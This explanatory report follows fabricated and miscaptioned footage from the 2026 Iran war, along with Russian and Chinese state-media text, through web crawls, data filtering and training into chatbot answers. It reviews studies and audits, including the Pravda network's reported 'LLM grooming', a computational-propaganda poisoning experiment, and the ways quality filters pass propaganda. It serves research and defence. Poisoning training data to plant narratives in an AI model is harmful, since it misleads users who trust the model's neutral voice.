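# Fabricated media about current events and what AI models learn as fact

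## How footage of a war becomes text that a model learns from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of what they can state about the world from text that automated programs copy from the public web. During a war, a good part of that text is about footage, including captions, news stories, broadcast transcripts and fact-checkers' corrections. When the footage is false, much of the writing about it is also false, and some of that writing ends up in the data companies use to train later models. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

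Fabricated media are images, video, audio or reports that depict something that did not happen, whether or not AI produced them. Miscaptioned media are genuine footage presented with a false place, date or event. Viewers can sometimes spot a fabricated clip by a visible flaw, such as a flag with the wrong shape, but a miscaptioned clip has no such flaws because the footage is genuine.

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran fired missiles back. In *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, a New York Times investigation, Thompson (2026) counted more than 110 distinct AI-generated images and videos about the war in two weeks. People saw them millions of times on X, TikTok and Facebook. The count is best read as a minimum, because it includes only what the reporters found and leaves out old footage with new captions.

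An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted mentions of AI in Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts on X. More than 5,000 notes had mentioned AI since the start of the conflict. About 8 percent of notes did so over the preceding two months, compared with 1.5 percent at the time of the 2024 US election. These are accusations rather than confirmed fakes, and some probably concern genuine footage that somebody found inconvenient.

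Real footage of earlier, unrelated events also circulated as scenes of the war. Weyand (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found footage of a 2015 explosion in China presented as the bombing of Tel Aviv. AAP FactCheck's *Unrelated clips misrepresented as Middle East war scenes* traced footage of burning cars "near Tel Aviv", in which a Dunkin' Donuts logo was visible on a door, to a 2025 plane crash in Philadelphia.

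### The path of one clip

The origin of one video of missiles striking Tel Aviv is unusually well documented. On 2 March 2026, two linked accounts, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, posted it with a caption that evidently included the prompt typed into a video generator. The prompt described the distant camera position, the faint sirens and the bright streak falling towards the city. The caption ended, "This video is created with AI and is intended for entertainment purposes only," so anyone who saw the video on those accounts could learn from the caption that it was fabricated. *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026* (Malashenko, 2026), a fact check for the site Lead Stories, recorded both the prompt and the disclaimer.

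A day later, an X user posted the same video without the disclaimer, adding a line in Arabic that means "Israel is burning now". An Australian Facebook user shared a screenshot, evidently from the same clip, and wrote that the footage "has been verified as genuine". In *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Atkinson (2026) used a reverse image search to trace the clip to Instagram, where it appeared with the prompt and the disclaimer. Atkinson also pointed out a misshapen Israeli flag and warped solar panels on the roofs. Šehović (2026) reports in *AI Videos and Images Do Not Show Real Scenes From the War* that the clip drew 38,000 views on the Facebook page of a local news portal in the Balkans.

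Šehović notes that Iran did strike Tel Aviv on 3 March. A sentence such as "Iranian missiles hit Tel Aviv on Tuesday" would therefore be true even if its writer knew of the attack only from the fake clip. The clip falsified the scale of the damage and falsely made Israel's air defences look helpless. A model that learned from text about the clip could pick up the true event and the false picture of it from the same sentence, and no simple list of false claims would separate them.

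The clip seems to have reached the ordinary press too. Alphonso (2026) reported in *Video Of Iranian Missiles Bombarding Tel Aviv Is AI-Generated* that the Times of India had run a video as real, under a headline about missiles bypassing Israel's defences. Alphonso did not trace that video to its first post, but the description (deformed parked cars, distorted solar panels) fits the clip. The claim now appeared in an article on a very large newspaper's site, so it no longer depended on a social media post that a platform might delete or label.

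Suspect photographs sometimes reached news outlets through photo agencies. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* describes how Der Spiegel removed several pictures, very likely AI-generated, from its Iran coverage. An agency called SalamPix had supplied them, and they entered German image databases through a French agency, Abaca Press. Die Zeit, Stern and the broadcaster WDR were also among the outlets affected.

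### What a crawler collects and what it misses

A web crawl is an automated mass copy of web pages. Common Crawl, the most important one for language models, follows links from site to site and copies about three billion pages in a cycle. It gives priority to addresses near the centre of the web's network of links, so it is more likely to copy a national newspaper than a page nobody links to. It also obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages not to crawl, so much of social media is missing.

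The original Tel Aviv clip, with its disclaimer, was posted on Facebook and Instagram, which the crawler mostly does not visit. The newspaper article and the fact-checks were on the open web, which it does visit, so almost everything a later model can learn about the clip comes from what other people wrote about it. Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.19 billion pages collected from 10 to 23 April, including 660.5 million at addresses new to the archive. By then the misreporting and the corrections had both been online for more than a month.

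Corrections sometimes appear too late to be collected in the same crawl as the false claim. On 9 August an X account presented an AI-generated video as an Iranian strike on Ben Gurion Airport. Annie Lab's *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026) found no verified information to support the claim and showed that the video was older than the supposed event, but was not published until 24 August. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the August crawl ran from 7 to 20 August. The archive could therefore include any open web page that repeated the claim within a few days, but not Annie Lab's correction.

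Speech in a video also becomes text when the site publishes a transcript. A Oneindia news video on Dailymotion, for example, has a time-stamped transcript on its page, so a crawler can collect the narrator's lines about missiles breaking through Israel's air defences as ordinary text. Nothing suggests that this video is false, but a crawler could collect the narration of a fake video in the same way.

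Fact-checks are unusual because a good one quotes the false claim at length before rejecting it. Atkinson's article reproduces a breathless caption about ballistic missiles "destroying everything in their path" and rejects it further down, in a sentence of five words. A model that learns from the whole page can connect the claim to its rejection, but that connection may be lost if a later step splits the page.

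People who re-uploaded the clip removed the disclaimer and the first poster's name before any crawler reached it. Text collection then discards the video, including the bent flag and the odd smoke. It also discards hidden signals. Atkinson identified another fake, an image of a burning US base in Erbil, from an invisible digital watermark, which a written description of the image would not contain.

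### From raw pages to training text

Most of a raw crawl is useless for training a model, so developers throw nearly all of it away. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the numbers for each stage. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and had 9.7 billion left before choosing the final mix.

First, software extracts the main body of each page by removing code, menus and advertising. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) also removes headers and footers as irrelevant. They usually are, but they often contain the date, the byline and the name of the outlet. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own pipeline with four well-known ones and concludes that existing pipelines do not keep the publication date. Its own pipeline keeps the date by running a second extraction tool. Without dates, a report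 from the first night of a war and a correction from the following month reach the model as two contradictory pages.

Simple rules then discard spam, pages that are too short or repetitive, and pages in unwanted languages. For Olmo 3, this removed 84.6 percent of the documents.

The next step is deduplication, the removal of copies. The Olmo developers deleted exact copies, which made up 67 percent of what was left, then near-copies, and then long passages that recurred across pages. If fifty sites print the same false agency report word for word, only one copy remains, which removes much of the advantage of repetition. But if each site rewrites the story, all fifty versions can stay. Where several near-copies exist, the Olmo pipeline keeps the one that the crawler fetched most recently. This helps when a newspaper has since corrected its article, but it can preserve the error when another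 site copied the uncorrected version later.

The remaining pages go through a quality filter, a small model that gives each page a score. Developers drop the low-scoring pages and sometimes repeat the high-scoring ones. The score reflects only how closely a page resembles the examples of good text used to train the filter. The Olmo developers trained theirs to distinguish chatbot conversations and posts from a forum of plain-language explanations from ordinary web text. This training does not teach a filter to tell a true report of an airstrike from an invented one.

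*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested this directly on a reconstruction of the filter behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That filter learned to separate books, Wikipedia and a selection of recommended web pages from random pages. The reconstruction scored 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and the scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). The filter had learned to recognize the style of news writing, which unreliable outlets also use.

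The filter in that test was crude, and filters have improved since, but the weakness remains. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three current filters in the study gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. At the usual threshold, between 5 and 7 percent of the pages, depending on the filter, went from rejected to accepted. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting is never perfectly faithful, so these percentages are approximate. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that such filters help by removing bad text, and that the text they keep need not resemble the good text they were given as an example.

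Some newer pipelines try to score accuracy. Gan and colleagues had three large models, including GPT-5, grade some 60,000 documents on criteria that included the reliability of the information, then trained a far smaller model to imitate the grades. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also lists factual accuracy among the qualities it scores. This is an advance for settled knowledge, since a grader trained on chemistry can mark down bad chemistry. But the grader can draw only on the page and its own training. If the page describes a strike that took place after that training ended, the grader has nothing to check it against, and a fluent fabrication full of place names and casualty figures will probably look as accurate as a true report.

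Gan and colleagues' pipeline also scores single sentences and keeps only those above a threshold. Its rules favour sentences that hold a paragraph together, which should protect many corrections. Still, a short denial has to score above the threshold separately from the dramatic quotation it denies.

### Learning, cutoffs and live search

Pretraining is the main stage of training. The model reads an enormous amount of text, 5.9 trillion tokens in the case of Olmo 3 (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each point it estimates how likely every possible next token is. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the quantity

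−log p(next token | all the tokens before it),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. That is the whole objective. It has no term for truth. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts it in terms of matching the distribution of what humans write. If the text reads "Iranian missiles flattened the towers", the model improves by expecting those words, and if another text reads "the video is AI-generated", it improves by expecting those too. Which of the two it will state when somebody asks depends on how often each occurs and in what surroundings, and on later training that shapes how it answers questions.

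Developers use continual pretraining to update a model on newer events without starting from scratch each time. They continue training an existing model on more recent text. This new batch is small compared with the original collection, and a current war may make up a much larger share of the batch than of the original.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Olmo 3's web text ended on 31 December 2024, about a year before the report on the model came out, and its Wikipedia data ended in March 2023. JoyAI-LLM Flash, from April 2026, used Common Crawl data up to October 2025. All of this data predates the Tel Aviv clip, so only models trained on later data can learn from text about it. With lags this long, any effects on training appear long after the public has stopped sharing the footage.

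Chatbots can still answer questions about last night's news through retrieval. The system fetches web pages or posts when somebody asks, and the model composes its answer from them. A false page can therefore affect answers immediately, without any training. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, relayed findings by BBC Verify about an AI-generated clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, possibly the same one, which had appeared in more than 300 posts. Some users asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, whether the clip was authentic, and in several cases Grok wrongly said it was. Brookings noted that Grok had also flagged videos of Benjamin Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fed rumours about the Israeli prime minister's whereabouts. Because people were asking while the footage was still spreading, Grok's errors almost certainly did not come from pretraining on text about it.

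An error from retrieval can disappear as soon as the page changes or the search system ranks a better page above it, but an error from pretraining stays in the model until someone retrains it. It can also appear in answers when the system retrieves nothing.

### Pictures and their captions

Models that take in images learn from pairs, each consisting of a picture from the web and the words that accompany it, usually a caption or the description that a site supplies for blind readers. Many such pairs are useless (a photograph of a shoe with the text "IMG_2041"), so builders of these datasets commonly check whether picture and words belong together. They use a model of the type of CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It turns the picture into one list of numbers, v, and the caption into another, t, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

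v · t / (|v| |t|).

The closer the score is to 1, the better the match, and the builders drop every pair below some threshold.

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that a video shared as an Iranian strike on Israel showed the November 2025 fire at Wang Fuk Court, a housing complex in Hong Kong. Suppose a still from the video enters a dataset with the caption "apartment towers burn in Tel Aviv after missile strike". The caption is right about the burning apartment towers, which are nearly all that a camera could confirm. A filter that compares images with captions could not detect the fire's cause or date from the still, and would find only slight evidence of the city. For the same reason, a photograph of a shelled street in Ukraine would pass as one of a street in Iran.

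A strong image model might recognise the architecture of Hong Kong and lower the score a little. But a threshold high enough to remove false captions on that basis would also remove honest news captions, because they too are full of names and dates that the picture does not show. Fabricated pictures may score even higher, since a generator that works from a written description produces an image to fit the words.

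It remains unclear how much this changes a model's answers, and there are two related disputes. The first is whether false war material is corrupting training. Some researchers point to propaganda that is already in web crawls and seems to show up in what models state. Others think the visible errors come mostly from live web search and that false material has so far done little harm to pretraining. The second dispute is whether developers should address the problem by selecting training data by its origin, training models to weigh who is making a claim, or teaching them to express more doubt about recent events.

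## The view that manipulated reporting is already shaping models

People who think false reporting is already corrupting training argue mostly from written propaganda and hardly at all from fake videos. Written propaganda is easier to trace because it often comes from known web addresses, so researchers can search for it in a crawl, and some of it is formulaic enough to recognise when a model repeats it. People who hold this view claim that the text is in the crawls, that models have learned it and that it has changed their answers. There is good evidence that the text is in the crawls. The evidence that it changes answers is fairly good for opinions about governments and much weaker for facts about events.

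### Publishing for crawlers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that automatically republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no reporting of their own. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it consists of 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the US non-profit American Sunlight Project, examined 108 of the network's newer domains and subdomains and concluded that the network "appears to be set up" to flood large language models (LLMs) with pro-Kremlin text. The project called this LLM grooming. Under its definition, quoted in The Daily Declaration (2025), a publisher grooms models when it acts with "malign intent" to make them more likely to reproduce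 a certain narrative or worldview.

A propagandist can reach crawlers without winning a human audience, by publishing pages that a program can find and copy. Software can produce such pages for almost nothing. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network publishes at least three million articles a year, or more than 8,000 a day. Nobody could read that many, and the repetition would put readers off, but a model learns a phrase better the more often it occurs in its training data.

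The project inferred this purpose from the network's behaviour. But the sites also try to rank highly in search engines, and a network aimed only at chatbots' live search would behave in much the same way. The publisher's motive doesn't change what a model learns from a page during training, though.

Material from the network can also reach training data through other sites. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, studied this through its Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), working with the Finland-based organisation CheckFirst. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and Community Notes on X often cited Pravda domains. When a Wikipedia editor repeats a claim from a Pravda page, a developer who blocks every Pravda domain will still collect the claim from Wikipedia.

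### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

A year later the lab searched Common Crawl itself. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports that the archive held only 37 of the network's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later. The network's English site made collection easy because it has a sitemap, a machine-readable list of page addresses that a crawler can follow. The site was also growing much faster than Common Crawl was copying it, so many pages remained uncollected.

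Forty thousand pages is about 0.002 percent of one monthly crawl of two billion, but a page about Ukraine competes only with other pages on the same question. Some questions are data voids, with so few reliable pages that a handful of false ones can dominate. DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to skew models' future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with little training text. The lab could not test this forecast because most of the network's articles are newer than the training data of any open model large enough for the test.

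DFRLab therefore tested an older article, which the Russian state broadcaster RT published in January 2023. The article promoted the Kremlin's false story about American and Ukrainian biological laboratories, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. DFRLab gave the article's opening to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a very large open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, and the model reproduced the text that followed almost word for word.

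This is a text-completion test, and it works because of the way pretraining works. A base model is what a developer has after pretraining and before teaching the model to hold a conversation. It does nothing but continue text. The probability that it produces a particular continuation is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

p(continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If a model had a 50% chance of guessing each next token of a news article from fluency alone, its chance of getting fifty in a row right would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. A long word-for-word match is therefore strong evidence that the passage was in the model's training data. This test works poorly on chatbots because their later training hides how the underlying model continues a text.

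The match does not show which page the model learned the passage from. Other sites may have copied the RT article, and Meta removes duplicates before training, so the 17 archived copies may have mattered less than copies elsewhere. It also does not show that the model treats the story as true, since a base model will complete a nursery rhyme or a famous hoax in the same way. DFRLab does not report asking Llama whether the laboratories existed. The answer might have been no, because a model can memorise an article and also learn from other pages that it is false.

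DFRLab ran the same test on Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from its site Reliable Russian News during 2023, but the lab could not get Llama to reproduce any of that material. It concluded that archiving is not enough to get a text into a model. That is probably right, because developers discard much of each crawl, but the test does not prove it. Models memorise only a small part of what they read, so the Doppelgänger pages could have been in Meta's training data without this test detecting them.

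Glassbridge, a network of public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names, failed for a different reason. Its pages are empty until a browser runs a script that fills in the text, and Common Crawl's program does not run scripts. DFRLab checked several of the archived pages and found no article in any of them. Press releases on Glassbridge sites do not depend on scripts, however, and Llama could reproduce almost exactly one that advertised a documentary about the Iraq War by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. The model could also recite the phone numbers of companies that had paid for announcements, so memorisation evidently has little to do with whether a text is political or persuasive.

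Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports far larger numbers, which need more caution. Brandizzi, who helped build the multilingual model Teuken, searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains that other investigators had linked to the network, and counted almost two million documents for 2024 alone. But the count begins in 2013, a decade before the English Pravda site began to grow, and two thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. The search probably caught well-known Ukrainian and Slovak newspapers with Pravda in their names. Brandizzi rated only 2.68 percent of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

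The same doubt affects Brandizzi's most striking result. In Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, the listed domains supplied 30 documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi takes this as a sign that quality filters let propaganda through. That may well be true, but if most of the documents came from real newspapers, the filter was right to rate them highly.

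### Six studies of state media

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, went further and tried to link the presence of such text to a change in models' answers. Their six studies, published in Nature in May, mostly concern China. They use the term "state-coordinated media" rather than "propaganda", and they drew on two collections of it: 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

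In study 1, the researchers looked for this writing in CulturaX, an open multilingual dataset made from Common Crawl. They listed the five-word sequences in each document and compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 0 for documents that share no sequence and 1 for identical documents. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match, a level at which human readers generally suspected copying. More than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword.

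Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites, where people had presumably copied or quoted the official wording. Those pages have no byline to show a reader or a model that the text began as a script from Beijing. The Tel Aviv clip similarly lost its disclaimer before it reached X.

Study 1 measured one open dataset. The makers of commercial models do not publish their datasets, so in study 2 the researchers used text completion. They chose the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models returned the rest nearly unchanged. The models did so for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases.

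This design is better than DFRLab's because it includes a comparison. The models reproduced phrases typical of the ordinary Chinese web no more often than the official phrases, even though the researchers estimated that the official phrases were harder to guess. The result makes it very likely that the companies trained on state-coordinated text. It does not show how much they used, because the researchers deliberately picked the phrases most likely to turn up.

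Study 3 is the only one in which the researchers changed what a model learned, and so the only direct experiment on training. They took Llama 2 13B, an older and much smaller Meta model that had seen hardly any Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date;
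- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX.

They then gave every version the same English-language training in following instructions and asked each one 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra Chinese text.

If the extra text had made no difference, the retrained model would have given the answer more favourable to the government in about half of these comparisons. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it did so in almost 80 percent of them when asked in Chinese. The other two sets also pushed the answers towards the government, but less. The gap between scripted and unscripted news matters most here. Both sets cover the same subjects in the same language and come from a controlled press, so something in the official wording or emphasis had its own effect.

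Some of the changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered no and described China as a democratic country. Training on the same number of ordinary web pages did not change the original answer. The slant also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text.

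The experiment's conditions favoured a strong effect. The model was trained on the official articles last, and models tend to retain material from late in training better than earlier material. Its earlier training also included very little Chinese text that could offset the articles. Waight and colleagues point out both facts and describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, since they do not know how closely it resembles the way companies train models. The effect may be weaker if a developer mixes the same articles into trillions of other tokens. Continual pretraining on a batch of recent news is closer to the experiment.

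In study 4 they looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking identical questions in Chinese and in English. They assumed that a model draws more on Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese. Nine research assistants then compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, with one answer in each pair translated so that the assistants could not tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

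An automated version, with a language model as the judge, produced the same result across four models. The slant was stronger in the larger models. Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.8 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The slant often extended to Russia and North Korea, but not to Britain or the United States.

Study 4 is a proper experiment on the effect of the question's language, and the researchers registered their plan for the human part in advance. As evidence about training data it is observational, because they neither knew nor controlled what the companies had trained on. Other causes could contribute to the gap between Chinese and English answers, since Chinese text written without official involvement may also be more favorable to China than English text is, and developers may put more work into correcting a model's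 English answers than its Chinese ones. Study 3 makes the researchers' explanation more believable, but it cannot show how much of the gap in GPT-3.5 or Claude came from state media.

Study 5 repeats the comparison with questions that real people had asked, 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The gap between Chinese and English answers remained, so the researchers' wording did not cause it.

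Study 6 extends the comparison to 37 countries. At least 70 percent of the speakers of each country's national language live in that country, so one government can have considerable influence over what is written in it. The team asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in both the national language and English, and compared the difference in answers with the country's press freedom score. The local-language answers favoured the government more than the English ones did in countries with less press freedom, and the gap grew as press freedom fell. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

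This is a correlation across countries, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Some have a small web with few independent writers, which would skew the available text even if state media published very little. The pattern did not appear when models were asked about the United States or China in the same languages, which rules out the explanation that models are more flattering in certain languages.

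The models in these studies are now old, but Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the main audits on current models in 2026. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed the official phrases far more often than the earlier ones. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89.

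Waight and colleagues write that none of the six studies is decisive on its own, but that state influence on training data best explains all of them. That seems a fair reading for their claim, which is about how favourably models describe governments. It would be quite a coincidence if the official text was in the data, was memorised and shifted a model in an experiment, yet had nothing to do with the same shift in commercial models.

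### Whose reporting is left in the crawl

The growing share of English state media text that comes from government-controlled outlets also supports this view. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, another open dataset built from Common Crawl. They divided the outlets into independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets under a government's editorial control, such as RT. The controlled outlets' share of the English state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

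The latest jump began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to independent publishers blocking crawlers, which raises the share of pages from outlets that still allow them. The researchers used each outlet's 2025 classification for every year, which exaggerates the trend a little. With the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent.

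The quantities are less alarming than the percentages. State media of every kind made up between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of the English pages in each crawl, and the share was lower in 2025 than in 2013. The "controlled" category includes the Qatari network Al Jazeera as well as RT, so pages in it are not necessarily false. State media make up a larger share in languages with less text, including 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in the dataset and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones. In Arabic, which matters more for wars in the Middle East, they supply 5.3 percent, and over four fifths of that comes from controlled outlets.

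Censorship also limits the text available to collect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, argues that most Russian-language web text comes from within Russia, where the law suppresses statements that contradict the official position. The model's developers filter their Russian-language data for this reason. A model trained on the unfiltered text would learn the official position as the consensus, because the text contains almost no dissent.

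Li and colleagues also compared how the two sides in the Russian-Ukrainian war write about Crimea. A Russian outlet describes the peninsula as "rejoining" Russia, while a Ukrainian one says Russia annexed it. The English-language sample contained 215,984 articles from Russian controlled media and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, so a model trained on it would be exposed to the Russian wording about fifty times as often. These counts don't show whether the model would adopt that wording. Li and colleagues tested how state media change a model's answers about disputed territories, but they supplied the articles with the questions, so the results concern retrieval and not training.

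Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared data and answers directly, for policy opinions and not for state media. They examined three families of open models whose training data is public. On eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they scored each dataset as

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. They then measured how consistently each model supported or opposed the same policies. The average correlation between data and model was 0.88.

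That is high, but each correlation rests on only eight points, and the one for the model Pythia was not statistically significant. The stances of the pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's opinions would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues call their result an association and do not claim that changing the data would change the model to the same degree. Their finding fits the idea that models absorb the balance of opinion in their data, but Study 3 by Waight and colleagues is much better evidence for it.

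### From a slanted answer to a false event

Supporters of this view often call the process laundering. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and has audited chatbots for Russian claims. Sadeghi says today's chatbots were trained on a "polluted information ecosystem" in which propaganda outlets imitate real ones. Waight and colleagues write that a model "severs information and opinion from their source". Someone reading RT can see the source, but a model trained on RT answers in its own neutral voice.

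The six studies support this view quite well for opinions, but none of them tested models on an event that never took place. A slant in favour of a government is different from a belief that something happened, meaning a stable tendency to answer and reason as if it had. A model can change its answer on whether China is an autocracy by stressing different true facts, because the question is partly a matter of judgement, but whether missiles flattened a particular street in Tel Aviv is a matter of fact.

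The training text differs as well. Official Chinese phrases recur for years almost unchanged, and censorship removes much of what would contradict them. Captions on the fake Tel Aviv clip varied between posts, and corrections soon followed. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. A viral clip meets none of these conditions, but a government would meet them all if it described an invented strike in the same terms for months in a language that few outsiders write.

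There is still reason to worry that false reports of events shape models. Pretraining treats facts and opinions alike, and a model may learn a short statement that a building was destroyed more easily than a favourable attitude to a political system. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, showed that some text planted on other people's web pages could survive collection and filtering and shift small models' preferences between brands, although later training removed most of the effect in the larger ones. Extending that result from opinions to events is again an inference.

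The RT article on biological laboratories comes closest to showing a false belief, because its central claim is a fabrication about the world and the model had certainly learned its words. A further test would still have to show that the model gives the false account, in wording unlike RT's, when asked ordinary questions about the laboratories.

There appears to be no direct evidence that fabricated or miscaptioned war footage is already shaping models. None of these researchers followed a fake video from its captions and news reports into a training dataset and then into a model's answers. DFRLab, Waight and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all worked with written articles, most of them openly published by states or their proxies. Timing partly explains the gap, because the model DFRLab used stopped learning in December 2023, more than two years before the first fake footage of the war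 with Iran.

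## The view that the danger to training is overstated

People who think the danger to training is overstated point out that chatbots have repeated false war stories within weeks of their publication, long before any model could have learned them in training. They argue that chatbots mostly pick up false stories through live search, on subjects with little other coverage online. They expect filters and a far larger amount of accurate reporting to protect what models learn in training. The evidence about search is good, but the claim about training is harder to judge because few researchers have tested chatbots in a way that could reveal a falsehood learned in training.

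For *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit of ten chatbots published that March, NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. A Russian influence operation had staged a video of the burning, but four chatbots repeated the story as fact. One of them cited a page from the Pravda network dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before the audit appeared, so that chatbot almost certainly found the page by searching.

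Chatbots with search also gave more correct answers and more false ones. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18 percent of responses in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Over that year the chatbots adopted live search and stopped declining to answer, so non-responses fell from 31 percent to zero. The remaining responses, which rejected the false claim, rose from 51 to 65 percent. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent, as one would expect if search supplied some of the false stories.

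### A pilot who did not exist

After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media claimed that the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. No such pilot existed. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that the Danish Defence Command told NewsGuard that several of its employees have that name but none is an F-16 instructor. Chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated the false story.

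Web pages with that name had previously referred to an obscure Danish immigrant to America in the 19th century. The pilot reported dead never existed, so there is no real coverage of his career or funeral, and a search for him finds mostly pages that repeat the invention. In a data void like this, nothing in the search results contradicts the story until somebody notices it and publishes a denial.

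Sadeghi contrasts this with the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news outlets covered extensively in many languages. When NewsGuard asked about it, every chatbot correctly blamed Russia except DeepSeek, which gave the Chinese government's position. Twenty pages carrying a false story make up 0.4 percent of the coverage if there are 5,000 accurate pages on the same subject, but 80 percent if there are only five. Small languages have more of these gaps in coverage. Other testers found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda pages in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages.

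The same arithmetic applies to a web crawl, where the volume of accurate reporting strongly protects what a model learns about Bucha but does little to protect what it learns about Jepp Hansen.

### Why two audits disagree

The widely quoted claim that chatbots repeat Russian propaganda a third of the time comes from NewsGuard's March 2025 audit. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own audit that April and found a rate of 5 percent.

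| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each put in eight separate sessions per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading, or designed to extract misinformation | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Counts as repeating | Stating the false claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the false claim |
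| Repeated the claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

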